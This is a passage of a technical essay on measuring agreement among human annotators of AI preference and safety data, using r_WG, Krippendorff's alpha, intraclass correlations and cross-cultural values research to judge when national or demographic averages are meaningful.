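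With two options, σ² is (2² − 1)/12, or 0.25. Suppose k of n annotators choose A. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance is:

S² = k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]

The panel contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of annotators, and in k(n − k) of these pairs the two people disagree. The share of pairs that disagree is therefore exactly 2S². Since r_WG is 1 − 4S², it equals one minus twice the share of pairs that disagree, which is the same as:

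r_WG = 2P − 1

P is the share of pairs of annotators that agree. The 36 annotators who split 22 to 14 form 630 pairs, of which 308 disagree, so P is 0.51. r_WG is 0.02, so by this measure the annotators agree hardly more than they would if each chose between the two answers at random.

An r_WG of 0.70 requires 85% of pairs of annotators to agree. In a large group, r_WG is roughly the square of the majority's lead, so the lead must be about 84 percentage points (92% to 8%). On LeBreton and Senter's bands, a 75% majority counts as a lack of agreement (r_WG = 0.25), and a 90% majority counts as moderate agreement (r_WG = 0.64).

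The test is stricter still for small panels. If everyone except one person chooses A, r_WG is 1 − 4/n:

| Annotators | r_WG with one dissenter | Chance that random annotators are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 14 | 0.71 | 0.01% |

With fewer than 14 annotators, a single dissenter puts the index below the 0.70 cutoff. Panels of three can only score 1 or −1/3, so the index only shows whether the vote was unanimous. Three people choosing at random will be unanimous a quarter of the time, so a developer who keeps only the comparisons with "perfect agreement" would keep many of these chance agreements. Even a unanimous vote in a panel of five isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Lindell, Brandt and Whitney recommend at least ten raters for indices of this kind, based on how they behave in small samples.

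Replacing negative values with 0 is especially misleading for small panels. If three annotators choose at random on each of many comparisons, a quarter of the panels score 1 and the rest score −1/3, so the average is 0, as it should be for random choices. Replacing the negative scores with 0 raises the average to 0.25.

In large panels, a vote can differ significantly from coin tossing even when annotators agree very little. Among 36 annotators, a vote of 25 to 11 is significant, but its r_WG is only 0.13. Among 1,000 annotators, a vote of 532 to 468 is significant with an r_WG below 0.01.

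The other two indices work poorly when there are only two options. The mean then fixes the variance, so the observed variance is always the largest possible. This makes a_WG −1 for every vote that isn't unanimous, whether the split is 18 to 18 or 35 to 1, and undefined for a unanimous vote. The average deviation does vary with the split, but its cutoff of A/6 becomes 1/3, which a 79% majority meets. A vote of 29 to 7 among the 36 annotators would therefore pass on average deviation but fail badly on r_WG, at 0.36. The hypothetical vote of 33 to 3 narrowly fails on r_WG, at 0.69.

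Bias affects r_WG here too. Suppose annotators with no opinion choose the longer answer 80% of the time. The baseline variance is then 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and a 92% majority for the longer answer has an r_WG of only about 0.53. Reaching 0.70 would take a majority of about 95%. Showing each annotator the answers in random order removes a shared bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards length, because the same answer is longer for everybody.

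### How r_WG relates to kappa and alpha

Annotation studies seldom report r_WG. They usually report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. For categories such as A and B, all three have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a choice between two answers, r_WG sets chance agreement at one half, which turns the formula into 2P − 1. Kappa and alpha instead estimate chance agreement from how often the raters used each label across the whole dataset. If developers assign the labels A and B at random, raters will choose each label about half the time, and alpha will be close to the average r_WG. When raters use one label much more often than the other, alpha and the average r_WG can be very different.

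For example, suppose annotators mark 95% of chatbot answers as harmless and 5% as harmful, and 92% of pairs agree. The average r_WG is 0.84, which looks strong. But two annotators who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so alpha is only about 0.16. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, discusses such unexpected results, known as the paradoxes of kappa, and proposes a more stable coefficient.

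Both figures are correct. The r_WG shows that annotators mostly give the same label to the same answer, while the alpha shows that they agree poorly on which answers are harmful. A developer needs the r_WG to claim that people find a particular answer harmless, but the alpha is a concern when training a harmfulness detector.

The relation is just as close for ratings on a scale. If every answer has the same number of raters, the version of alpha for such ratings is:

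alpha = 1 − (average variance within answers) / (variance of all the ratings together)

Alpha is r_WG with a baseline taken from the data instead of from imaginary random raters. Suppose ratings of the same answer have an average variance of 0.6 on a five-point scale, so that r_WG is 0.70. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and all the ratings together have a variance of 2, alpha is also 0.70. If all the answers are fairly good and the total variance is 0.8, alpha is 0.25, although the annotators agree as closely as before. A low alpha can therefore mean that the answers were too similar to tell apart.

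This conversion lets us compare recent preference data with the 85% requirement. In the 2026 study of short stories, alpha was 0.07. If that figure comes from the annotators' two-way votes, about 54% of pairs agreed, and the average r_WG was about 0.08. The comparison is less direct for OpenAI's CoVal, whose scores predicted individual raters' choices a little over 60% of the time. In a large group that just met the 0.70 cutoff, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 92% of the time. Some of that gap must come from errors in the scores. Two examples can't establish what is typical, but the cutoff would exclude a lot of the data that developers want to use.

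Annotators with the same values can fail the cutoff, because under the Bradley-Terry model people with identical tastes choose inconsistently when two answers are close in quality. The better answer has to be about 2.4 points ahead for 92% of them to choose it. If it is one point ahead, each person chooses it 73% of the time, about 61% of pairs of annotators agree, and r_WG is 0.21. The lukewarm and divided countries both have an r_WG of 0.02 when their votes split 22 to 14, so the developer has to ask the same people again to tell the two countries apart.

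## Testing whether groups differ and whether their averages are reliable

A developer can calculate r_WG, the index of agreement, from one country's ratings alone, but needs panels from several countries to test whether ratings differ by country. Organizational climate researchers compare groups using two intraclass correlations. ICC(1) is the share of the variance in individual ratings that lies between groups, and ICC(2) is the reliability of the groups' averages. Adding raters to each group raises ICC(2) but not ICC(1), so a country's average can be very reliable even when knowing someone's country hardly helps to predict their rating.

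### Splitting the variance

Both indices come from a one-way analysis of variance. Field (2005) writes the underlying model as:

x_ij = μ + r_i + e_ij

Applied to annotators, x_ij is the rating that person j in country i gives an answer, and μ is the overall average. The country effect r_i is the distance between country i's average and the overall one, and e_ij is the distance between the person's rating and the country's average. If σ²_B is the variance of the country effects and σ²_W is the variance of people around their own country's average, then:

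ICC(1) = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W)

The averages of small panels differ by luck even if the countries are identical. With k raters per country, luck adds σ²_W/k to the variance of the averages. The analysis of variance removes this using two quantities called mean squares. MS_W is the average variance within countries, and it estimates σ²_W. MS_B is k times the variance of the country averages, and it estimates kσ²_B + σ²_W. Subtracting MS_W from MS_B and dividing by k leaves an estimate of σ²_B, so:

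ICC(1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1)MS_W)

ICC(2) is the share of the variance of the averages that isn't luck, which is σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W/k). In mean squares:

ICC(2) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

Combining the two gives the Spearman-Brown formula again, with ICC(1) as the reliability of a single rater:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Suppose four people in each of three countries rate the same answer. The ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 5 in country X, 2, 4, 5 and 5 in country Y, and 1, 1, 2 and 4 in country Z. The averages are 3, 4 and 2, so their variance is 1 and MS_B is 4. MS_W is 2.22. ICC(1) is therefore 0.17 and ICC(2) is 0.44. F, the ratio of MS_B to MS_W, is 1.8. If the countries did not differ, F would be at least this large about 22% of the time, so these ratings are weak evidence that they do.

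An older measure, eta-squared, doesn't correct for chance and is 0.29 for the same ratings. In their guide to multilevel research, Klein and Kozlowski (2000) warn that eta-squared rises when researchers divide the same people into more groups. If a developer sorts 200 annotators at random into 10 groups of 20, group membership will explain about 4.5% of the variance on average, purely by chance. With 40 groups of five, it will explain about 20%. A developer who divides a panel by country, age and sex at once could easily mistake this chance effect for evidence that demographics matter.

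### How more raters make an average reliable

The table shows ICC(2) for panels of different sizes.

| Raters per country | ICC(2) if ICC(1) is 0.01 | ICC(2) if ICC(1) is 0.05 | ICC(2) if ICC(1) is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 36 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |

If ICC(1) is 0.05, increasing the number of raters per country from 10 to 50 raises ICC(2) from 0.34 to 0.72, past the usual standard for a reliable average. But 95% of the variance still lies within countries, because adding raters doesn't change that share. Knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in predicting their rating by only about 2.5%. Assuming opinions are normally distributed, even if one country is a standard deviation above the average country and another is a standard deviation below it, a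 random person from the higher country would rate higher than a random person from the lower one only about 63% of the time.

The same thing happens in real data. In *Multilevel Models in R*, a guide to statistical software, Bliese analyses the answers of 5,400 people in 99 groups. On one question about leadership, group membership accounts for about 9% of the variance, yet ICC(2) is 0.84 because the groups have 55 members on average. On a question about using religion to cope, ICC(1) is 0.01 and ICC(2) is only 0.35, so groups of that size don't make every average reliable.

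A high ICC(2) therefore supports the narrow claim that another panel recruited in the same way would probably rank the countries in a similar order. This is useful to a developer who wants to report that blunt answers are less popular in one country than in another.

### What counts as a high value

Nijstad and colleagues cite the customary benchmarks from LeBreton and Senter. An ICC(1) of 0.01 is a small effect, 0.10 is medium and 0.25 is large, while ICC(2) should ideally exceed 0.60 or 0.70. In the published team studies they examined, ICC(1) averaged 0.25 and ICC(2) averaged 0.58. The typical study thus reports a large group effect but a team average that falls just short of reliable. This is possible because, under the formula, an ICC(1) of 0.25 gives an ICC(2) of 0.58 when about four people rate each team.

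Annotation panels can easily have a small ICC(1) and a high ICC(2), because a developer can recruit hundreds of people per country. A developer who reports only ICC(2) could therefore claim better results than most team research just by recruiting more people.

Typical ICC(1) values also depend on the question being asked. Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks (2017), in *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models*, report that ICC(1) is often below 0.05 for strain and mental health, 0.15 or more for perceptions of leadership, and between 0.15 and 0.25 for school achievement. People in one unit have the same leader, but much of their mental health comes from outside the unit. By analogy, ICC(1) for personal taste in chatbot answers might be closer to the bottom of this range than the top, but this is a guess.

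Researchers often treat a statistically significant F as enough to justify averaging, although James objected that even a trivial effect can be significant in a large sample. With 300 raters in each of five countries, an ICC(1) of 0.005 would be significant, even though 99.5% of the variance would lie within countries.

Nijstad and colleagues point out that a low ICC(1) is ambiguous too, because it can result from disagreement within groups, similarity between them, or both. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of 1.9 within countries and 0.1 between them. ICC(1) and r_WG are both 0.05, so people disagree almost as much as random raters would. If the variances are instead 0.19 and 0.01, ICC(1) is still 0.05, but r_WG is about 0.90, and people nearly agree both within and across countries.

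Inconsistent annotators also lower ICC(1), since their random changes of mind add to the variance within countries. If inconsistency makes up 0.9 of the 1.9 variance within countries, differences between countries account for about 9% of the variance in people's settled opinions, rather than 5%. The developer could estimate how much of the variance comes from inconsistency by asking some questions twice.

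ICC(1) also depends on which groups the researcher compares. Nijstad and colleagues advise team researchers to include a more diverse collection of teams, because this raises the share of variance between teams. Suppose large panels in four countries each have an average of 3 and a variance of 1. ICC(1) is about 0. If the developer replaces one country with another whose average is 4, ICC(1) rises to 0.20, though nobody in the other three countries has changed an answer. A developer therefore can't apply a published ICC(1) for "country" to a different set of countries.

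Klein and Kozlowski note that intraclass correlations summarize the whole sample and can look satisfactory even if some groups are badly divided. For example, the correlation could be high across ten countries because nine have strong and differing preferences, even though annotators in the tenth are evenly split. To find that country, the developer needs to calculate r_WG separately for each one.

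### Agreement among people who are not a team

The opposite problem occurs when r_WG is high but groups don't differ. Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, compared r_WG and the intraclass correlations across the published literature, a large multinational sample of student teams, and a large sample of "pseudo teams" that they assembled at random. The members of a pseudo team had not rated the same team, so a shared team could not explain any agreement among them.

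The results supported the usual cutoffs for the intraclass correlations. But values of r_WG that researchers generally accept could sometimes reflect what Woehr and colleagues call pseudo-agreement, agreement between raters that doesn't come from rating the same thing. If most students give their teams high marks, any group of students will appear to agree, even if they rated different teams. Woehr and colleagues conclude that when intraclass correlations are low, it is difficult to tell whether a high r_WG reflects agreement or pseudo-agreement.

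In Bliese's data, the same 5,400 people reported their work hours on an 11-point scale, and the average r_WG in the 99 real groups was 0.74, above the usual cutoff. Bliese then shuffled people into 990 random groups of the same sizes. The average variance was 3.32 in the random groups and 2.65 in the real ones. With the same baseline variance of 10, the random groups have an r_WG of about 0.67. Most of the apparent agreement therefore comes from people working fairly similar hours whatever group they are in.

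The real groups still agreed significantly more than the random ones, though the difference varied between groups. In 46 of the 99 real groups, the variance was lower than in 90% of the random groups. Chance alone would produce about 10 such groups. Shuffling is therefore more informative than a single average, because it shows which groups have unusual agreement.

A developer could run the same check on annotators:

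1. Calculate r_WG for each country and answer, and ICC(1) across countries.
2. Shuffle the country labels among the annotators, keeping each country's panel the same size.
3. Recalculate the indices, and repeat the shuffle about a thousand times.
4. Compare the real values with the range of shuffled ones.

When shuffling annotators across countries, the developer should keep each person's ratings together. Some people are lenient about everything, and shuffling single ratings would spread their leniency across countries and make the random groups too much alike. If the panels rated different answers, the developer also has to shuffle only among people who rated the same ones. Otherwise a country that happened to receive better answers would seem to have more generous raters. A single shuffle isn't enough, because random groups sometimes differ slightly by chance. In one simulation by Bliese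 and colleagues, 1,000 people in 100 random groups had an ICC(1) of 0.013.

The random groups that Orlikowski and colleagues used as a control follow the same reasoning, though they tested prediction and not agreement.

Suppose Brazilian annotators have an r_WG of 0.80 for a polite answer, and shuffled groups average 0.79. The Brazilians do agree, but so would almost any group drawn from the whole pool. If the shuffled groups averaged 0.40 instead, the country label would be very informative. Shuffling also avoids the need to choose a hypothetical random baseline, because it uses how people actually answer. Klein and Kozlowski think this deals with one of the most serious ambiguities in r_WG, but they add that it makes the index more like those that compare variance within groups to total variance. An opinion that everyone in the world holds would fail the shuffling test, and there is disagreement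 about whether it should.

### Whether groups have to differ

In 1992, Yammarino and Markham used George's data to question whether moods and absences in work groups were really group phenomena, because the groups did not seem to them to differ enough. George and James replied in 1993 that agreement within groups is sufficient.

A hospital example supports George and James. If every ward follows the same strict safety rules, the nurses on each ward may agree that safety comes first. The ward averages then hardly differ and ICC(1) is near zero, but it would be odd to conclude that no ward has a safety climate. Adding a dangerous ward to the study would raise ICC(1) without changing the climate on the other wards.

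Klein and Kozlowski accept that agreement can be high even if group averages don't differ, but they say that measures of shared team properties should ideally also vary between teams. One reason is that a researcher can't study the effects of safety climate if every ward has the same one, just as nobody would study the effects of wealth using only multimillionaires. They also observe that a strong organizational culture can make people alike within and across teams. In that case the hospital may be the right level of analysis, because the agreement comes from the hospital's rules rather than from individual wards.

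The most demanding approach is within and between analysis (WABA), which requires differences between groups to be large as well as statistically significant. Klein and Kozlowski report that its strictest standard requires at least 75% of the variance to lie between groups, and its most liberal requires an eta-squared above 0.50. Team research would seldom meet even the liberal one. With an ICC(1) of 0.25 and four people per team, the expected eta-squared is only about 0.44, even though small groups inflate it.

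For annotation, the two sides are defending different claims. George and James are right that people in Brazil can share a preference that people in Kenya and Sweden also hold. A developer can support the claim that Brazilians share it by showing that they agree with each other. But the developer needs to show that Brazilians differ from people in other countries to attribute the preference to Brazil, or to justify a separate reward model for Brazilian users. If 92% of people in all three countries choose answer A, one reward model is enough for that comparison.

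### Finding group effects with unreliable averages

Small teams seldom have reliable averages, and reviewers sometimes dismiss a study because its ICC(2) is low. Bliese and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because a study can detect group-level effects without a high ICC(2).

Bliese and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, which they compare to people estimating the temperature of 100 rooms on two days, with different people each day. The temperatures stay the same, so the true correlation between the two days is 1. Individual estimates are unreliable, with an ICC(1) of about 0.15. Bliese and colleagues varied the number of people per room and tested whether the relationship between room averages was stronger than that between individual estimates. In these tests, a t value of about 2 is statistically significant.

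| People per room | ICC(2) | Correlation between room averages | t value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| 10 | About 0.65 | 0.61 | 6.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 26.9 |

With only two people per room, the test barely detected the effect, although ICC(2) was about half the usual standard. Bliese and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation made the effect as easy as possible to detect by starting from a perfect correlation. Detecting a weaker relationship would have required more rooms or more people.

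Groups can matter even when ICC(1) is small. Bliese and colleagues describe a study of 7,382 soldiers in 99 US Army companies, in which company membership accounted for only 4.3% of the variance in well-being. The correlation between work hours and well-being was −0.16 among individual soldiers but −0.71 among company averages. Bliese and colleagues suggest that long average hours reflect demands imposed on the whole company, since few groups would choose to work 14 hours a day. An individual may work long hours for many other reasons.

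A developer with small panels in many countries could still learn whether countries that rate blunt answers lower also produce more complaints about them, but only with enough countries. OpenAI's collective alignment study covered 19, and a correlation between 19 pairs of country averages must be above about 0.46 to be significant. The simulation's correlation of 0.24 would not have been significant with that many countries.

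The argument does not justify treating an unreliable average as a particular country's preference. A test across 100 rooms can succeed even when the estimate for any one room is badly wrong, because the errors partly cancel across rooms. But a reward model for Brazil would depend on Brazil's average alone. With an ICC(2) of 0.34, about two thirds of the variance in the countries' averages comes from chance in who did the rating.

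Nijstad and colleagues describe one remedy for team research, which is to use a multilevel model to pull unreliable group averages towards the overall average. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each group's distance from the overall average by ICC(2). Suppose the overall average is 3, Brazil's average is 4, and ICC(1) is 0.05. The estimate for Brazil is 3.34 with 10 raters and 3.72 with 50. This helps keep the developer from reading too much into a small panel's ratings, but it may also make countries with few raters look more like everyone else than they are.

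Researchers sometimes adjust a correlation between group averages upward to compensate for unreliable measurement. *Relationships Between Shared Group Properties* (2026) tested the two adjustments most common in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and found in simulations that they often overestimate true relationships, sometimes severely. A low ICC(2) therefore doesn't justify assuming that the true relationship is strong when the observed one is weak.

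### Who is missing from the panel

All these calculations describe only the people who answered. In a team survey, that is often nearly everyone, but one missing person can still matter. Suppose four members of a five-person team rate its climate 4 and the other rates it 1. The average is 3.4 and r_WG is 0.10. If the dissenter doesn't return the questionnaire, the average is 4 and r_WG is 1, which indicates perfect agreement. Nijstad and colleagues warn that an average is more likely to differ from the team's true value when more members don't respond, and they recommend a high response rate.

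A developer doesn't need to survey most of a country, because a random sample of 1,000 people gives about the same precision in a country of 5 million as in one of 200 million. But annotators are seldom a random sample. They have to hear about the work, want it, own a suitable device and often read English, and people who meet these conditions may have different preferences from people who don't.

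Suppose 30% of a country's adults might become annotators, and 92% of them prefer answer A. Among the other 70%, 30% prefer A. A large annotator panel would have an r_WG of about 0.70, enough to pass the usual cutoff. If other countries' panels differ from it, ICC(2) will approach 1 as the panels grow. Yet only 48.6% of the country's adults prefer A, so hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the developer more certain of a wrong estimate.

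Klein and Kozlowski explain ICC(2) with the average weight of 500 adults, which would hardly change if someone replaced half of them. This is true if the replacements come from the same population. If all 500 were jockeys, replacing 250 with other jockeys would also barely change the average, but that average would still be a poor estimate of what adults weigh.

Recruitment can also create differences between countries. If a company finds its annotators through universities in one country and through call centres in another, ICC(1) will include the difference between students and call-centre workers. Shuffling the country labels won't reveal the problem, because the two panels do differ. The company would have to recruit the same way in both countries, or compare students with students.

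Quotas and weights can bring a panel closer to the census in age, sex or education. They correct for characteristics the developer has recorded, on the assumption that the annotators resemble other people who share them. A retired farmer who signs up to rate chatbots may be unusual among retired farmers, and giving that person's ratings more weight would not correct for this. To check for such differences, the developer could ask a probability sample a few of the same questions and compare the answers. For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random and work to reach those who don't volunteer.

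## How far nations and demographic groups have been found to agree

Cross-cultural psychologists need to know whether people in a country agree closely enough for an average to describe them, just as a developer does with a panel of annotators. They mostly study values, such as how much people care about tradition or personal freedom, and many define culture as a system of shared meanings. Fischer (2009), in *Where Is Culture in Cross Cultural Research?*, worked out what this definition requires of researchers, combining composition models from organizational research with methods for checking that a question means the same thing in every country. In Chan's terms, a shared culture is a consensus construct, so a national average measures it only if people in the country agree.

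### Values within and between countries

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) tested how far people agree on values, using three datasets that each measured values differently. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries.

Fischer and Schwartz found that values varied much more within countries than between them. They also found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. Both can be true because people everywhere can rate a value similarly, with most of the small remaining differences being between people in the same country.

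Values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence had high importance and high consensus everywhere. Only conformity values, which concern obeying rules and not upsetting others, looked like good candidates for having a meaning that is shared within a country but differs between countries. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two other explanations for their results: that people rate themselves against their compatriots, and that nations use rating scales differently.

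A developer might therefore expect people within a nation to agree on some questions and not on others. For example, they may be more likely to agree on whether a chatbot should advise a user to defer to their parents, which touches on conformity, than on whether it should help users make their own decisions. This extrapolates from abstract values to chatbot answers, so the developer would still have to test it.

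Some researchers already check agreement before they publish national scores. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) evaluated a widely used values questionnaire among business professionals. They looked for dimensions that were reliable across cultures and on which people within a society agreed, then reported society scores for other researchers to use.

### What the 80% figure measures

The best-known estimate of disagreement within countries comes from *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), which pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework. The framework has four dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (valuing competition over care) and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the dimension, 79% to 84% of the variance lay within countries and the rest lay between them.

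Each data point was the average of a whole sample from one study, so the 16% to 21% is a share of the variance among sample averages, just as Drexler's 42% was a share of the variance among workgroup averages. James's correction applies here too. If a quarter of the total variance in individual answers lay between samples, countries would account for only about 4% to 5% of that total. The quarter is hypothetical, but the result is close to estimates from individual answers. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey responses, and Gerhart and Fang later reanalyzed the same data and put the share between 1% and 7%.

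The pooled data may also understate national differences. Taras and colleagues merged countries with too few studies into regions, such as Scandinavia and the Arab countries, which hides any differences between countries in the same region.

Taras and colleagues also compared country with other ways of grouping people. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than country did with 32 countries and regions. Country accounted for more of the variance in masculinity (18.5%, against 12.8% for occupation), although it has an advantage because it has more categories. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

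Age and gender were poor ways to group people, with nearly all of the variance falling within groups. The evidence on gender is weak because Taras and colleagues knew only the percentage of men in each sample. They compared samples that were under 35%, 35% to 65%, and over 65% male. Samples with 70% and 30% men would differ much less than men and women do, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

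Taras and colleagues accept using country to stand for culture when variance is small within countries and large between them. This standard combines the tests that r_WG and ICC(1) perform separately, and most national averages of values don't meet it.

### Culture as something outside individuals

Schwartz responded to these findings by redefining culture. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (2014) describes it as a hidden system of norms that underlies a society's institutions and justifies how they work. This system is external to individuals, so a society can have a culture even if its members don't share values.

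On Schwartz's account, a country has a competitive culture if its institutions run on competition, as when schools rank pupils publicly, firms promote the best performers, and newspapers celebrate winners. A person who grows up there may love or hate competition. The institutions push many people slightly towards it, while temperament and personal experience push them in all directions. Averaging over many people cancels much of the personal variation and leaves the common push, so the average can indicate the culture even if consensus is low.

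This resembles Glick's view of organizational climate. It also fits the statistics, since averages from large samples can be reliable even when country accounts for little of the variance.

But a reliable average need not come from institutions. If older people value tradition more, a country with an older population will have a higher average for tradition even if its schools, laws and newspapers are the same as other countries'. Schwartz explains how an average could reflect a culture even without consensus among its members, but his argument doesn't establish that any particular average does.

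If Schwartz is right, the developer with 36 annotators could more easily justify a claim about the norms behind a country's institutions than one about what its people want from a chatbot. The person who hates competition lives in a competitive culture but might still prefer a chatbot that never compares users with each other.

### Counting types of people

In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object to averaging people's answers into a national score. Psychologists check that a questionnaire's items are consistent with one another before averaging them. Witte and colleagues argue that researchers who compute national scores treat people like items but have no tradition of checking that the people's answers are consistent.

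Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who puts conformity first should rank tradition next and hedonism near the bottom. Witte and colleagues used this to write out ten ideal rankings, one for each value a person might put first. The rankings for conformity and hedonism correlate at −0.94, so one is almost the reverse of the other. Averaging the two gives every value a rank between 5 and 6.25 out of 10, so the average shows almost no priorities even though a person who fits either ranking has strong ones.

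Their alternative, the distribution approach, works as follows:

1. Correlate each person's ratings of the ten values with all ten ideal rankings.
2. Assign the person to the best-fitting type if the correlation is at least 0.50, and otherwise leave them unclassified.
3. Calculate the share of each type in each country.
4. Rank the types within each country by their share, and compare countries by these rankings.

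Witte and colleagues applied this to two rounds of the European Social Survey, with 53,441 and 38,974 people. The table shows the shares for some types in four countries in the earlier round.

| Country | Universalism | Benevolence | Conformity | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 28.4% | 26.4% | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| Germany | 20.7% | 19.1% | 3.8% | 33.7% |
| Bulgaria | 2.6% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 36.8% |
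| Israel | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 54.0% |

Universalism means concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence means concern for people one knows. Universalists were about 11 times as common in Finland as in Bulgaria, but most Finns were not universalists. The Finnish share in the later round was 32.0%, the highest of any country.

The method has three problems. About 30% of people fitted no type. Witte and colleagues counted them as an eleventh type when ranking the types in each country, although these people need not resemble each other. The threshold of 0.50 is also generous. If people gave ten scores at random, roughly a third of them would still match one of the ideal rankings closely enough to be classified. Finally, ranking the shares discards their size. In Finland, universalism led benevolence by 2 percentage points, but the ranking would be the same if it had led by 50.

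To use this approach, a developer would need ratings from each annotator on many related questions, not a single choice between A and B. With 30 questions about tone, the developer might find that a country has one large group that consistently wants bluntness and another that wants tact, and could report the size of each.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

If culture is shared meaning, people in a country should agree with each other more than people in randomly shuffled groups do. Fischer and Schwartz found such a pattern only for conformity.

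Schwartz's account needs evidence that institutions affect the averages. One test is to compare countries after matching people on age, education and occupation. If the national differences disappear, they came from the mix of people rather than from a common culture. Another test is to compare places that differ in one institution but are otherwise similar. Taras and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Engeser and colleagues that compared school textbooks in two German states, Baden-Württemberg and Bremen, to test the old idea that stories praising hard work instil a drive to achieve. The results were consistent with that idea. A third test is to follow migrants, whose values should shift with the years they spend under new institutions if the account is right.

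A culture that exists outside individuals should also affect them regardless of their own values. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites some evidence of this from earlier work by Vauclair and Fischer, in which countries' average ratings of how important values are to people predicted individuals' moral attitudes. However, people may call a value important because they personally prefer it or because their culture prescribes it, so the link can't show which motive is responsible. Asking about personal preferences and social expectations separately, as Vauclair and colleagues did with students in eight countries, helps to tell them apart.

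The distribution approach predicts that countries with the same average values can still differ in outcomes such as political conflict or life satisfaction if their mixes of types differ. For example, one country might be full of moderates, while another is half conformists and half hedonists. If their outcomes differ, the mix contains information that the average lacks. If the average predicts outcomes as well as the mix does in countries that researchers held back for testing, counting types adds little.

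Each of these accounts could be right about different values. A country might have a consensus on conformity, a competitive school system that many of its people dislike, and two opposed camps on religion.

### Agreement within groups of annotators

Annotation researchers have a measure designed for a similar question, the Group Association Index, which Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced in 2024. It compares two kinds of agreement about the same items, both corrected for chance. In-group cohesion is how much raters in a group agree with each other. Cross-group cohesion is how much they agree with raters outside the group. The index is the ratio of the two:

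Group Association Index = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

An index above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A group whose members agree on everything still has an index of 1 if everyone else agrees with them.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports these measures for a dataset of AI-generated images. Raters recruited for their age, ethnicity and gender scored each image together with its prompt, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

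| Group | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Group Association Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen X | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.97 |
| Millennial | 0.259 | 0.247 | 1.05 |
| Gen Z | 0.251 | 0.242 | 1.04 |
| Black | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| East Asian | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.98 |
| Latinx | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.99 |
| South Asian | 0.258 | 0.248 | 1.04 |
| White | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
| Men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 |
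| Women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |

In-group cohesion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is low for every group and differs very little from cross-group cohesion. Agreement about an image was slightly higher between two women than between a woman and a man, and slightly lower between two men. These figures don't support the claim that any of the ten groups shares a view of which images are harmful.

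The indices for millennials, white raters and women pass an ordinary significance test. But the table contains 30 figures, so one or two would be expected to pass by chance. After Mishra and colleagues corrected for this, only the index and the low cross-group cohesion for Black raters remained significant.

Black raters' index of 1.12 is high mainly because their agreement with raters outside the group (cross-group cohesion) was the lowest. Their in-group cohesion was lower than that of white, South Asian and millennial raters. If their cross-group cohesion had matched the average of the other four ethnic groups, their index would have been only 1.04.

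Another analysis by Mishra and colleagues in the same study fits this reading. They tested whether each group gave higher scores to items that other raters judged more severe. When the rest of the crowd set the standard, Black raters' scores matched it least well. This was no longer true when trained raters with written guidelines set the standard. Latinx and East Asian raters then had the weakest match on finer differences in severity. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms that marginalized groups notice and the crowd overlooks. They warn against using such measures to exclude a group. A developer who dropped raters for disagreeing with the crowd would have lost some of the judgments closest to the guidelines.

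Raters in smaller groups did not agree much more with each other. When Mishra and colleagues divided raters by both gender and ethnicity, the highest in-group cohesion was 0.293, for white women. South Asian women had the highest index, at 1.15. East Asian men had the lowest, at 0.91, which means they agreed less with each other than with raters outside their group. None of these results was significant after correction.

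The index is a ratio, so it does not measure the level of agreement. Cohesion of 0.90 within a group and 0.80 across groups gives an index of about 1.12, the same as for Black raters here. A developer should therefore report both cohesion values along with the index.

Cohesion, like Krippendorff's alpha, can also be low because the images were too similar to tell apart. If cohesion works like alpha for evenly spaced scores, a group with a cohesion of 0.257 could have an r_WG of 0.70 only if all its scores together had a variance of about 0.8 or less, compared with 2 for random scores. The raters could therefore have agreed fairly closely in absolute terms only if they gave most images similar scores.

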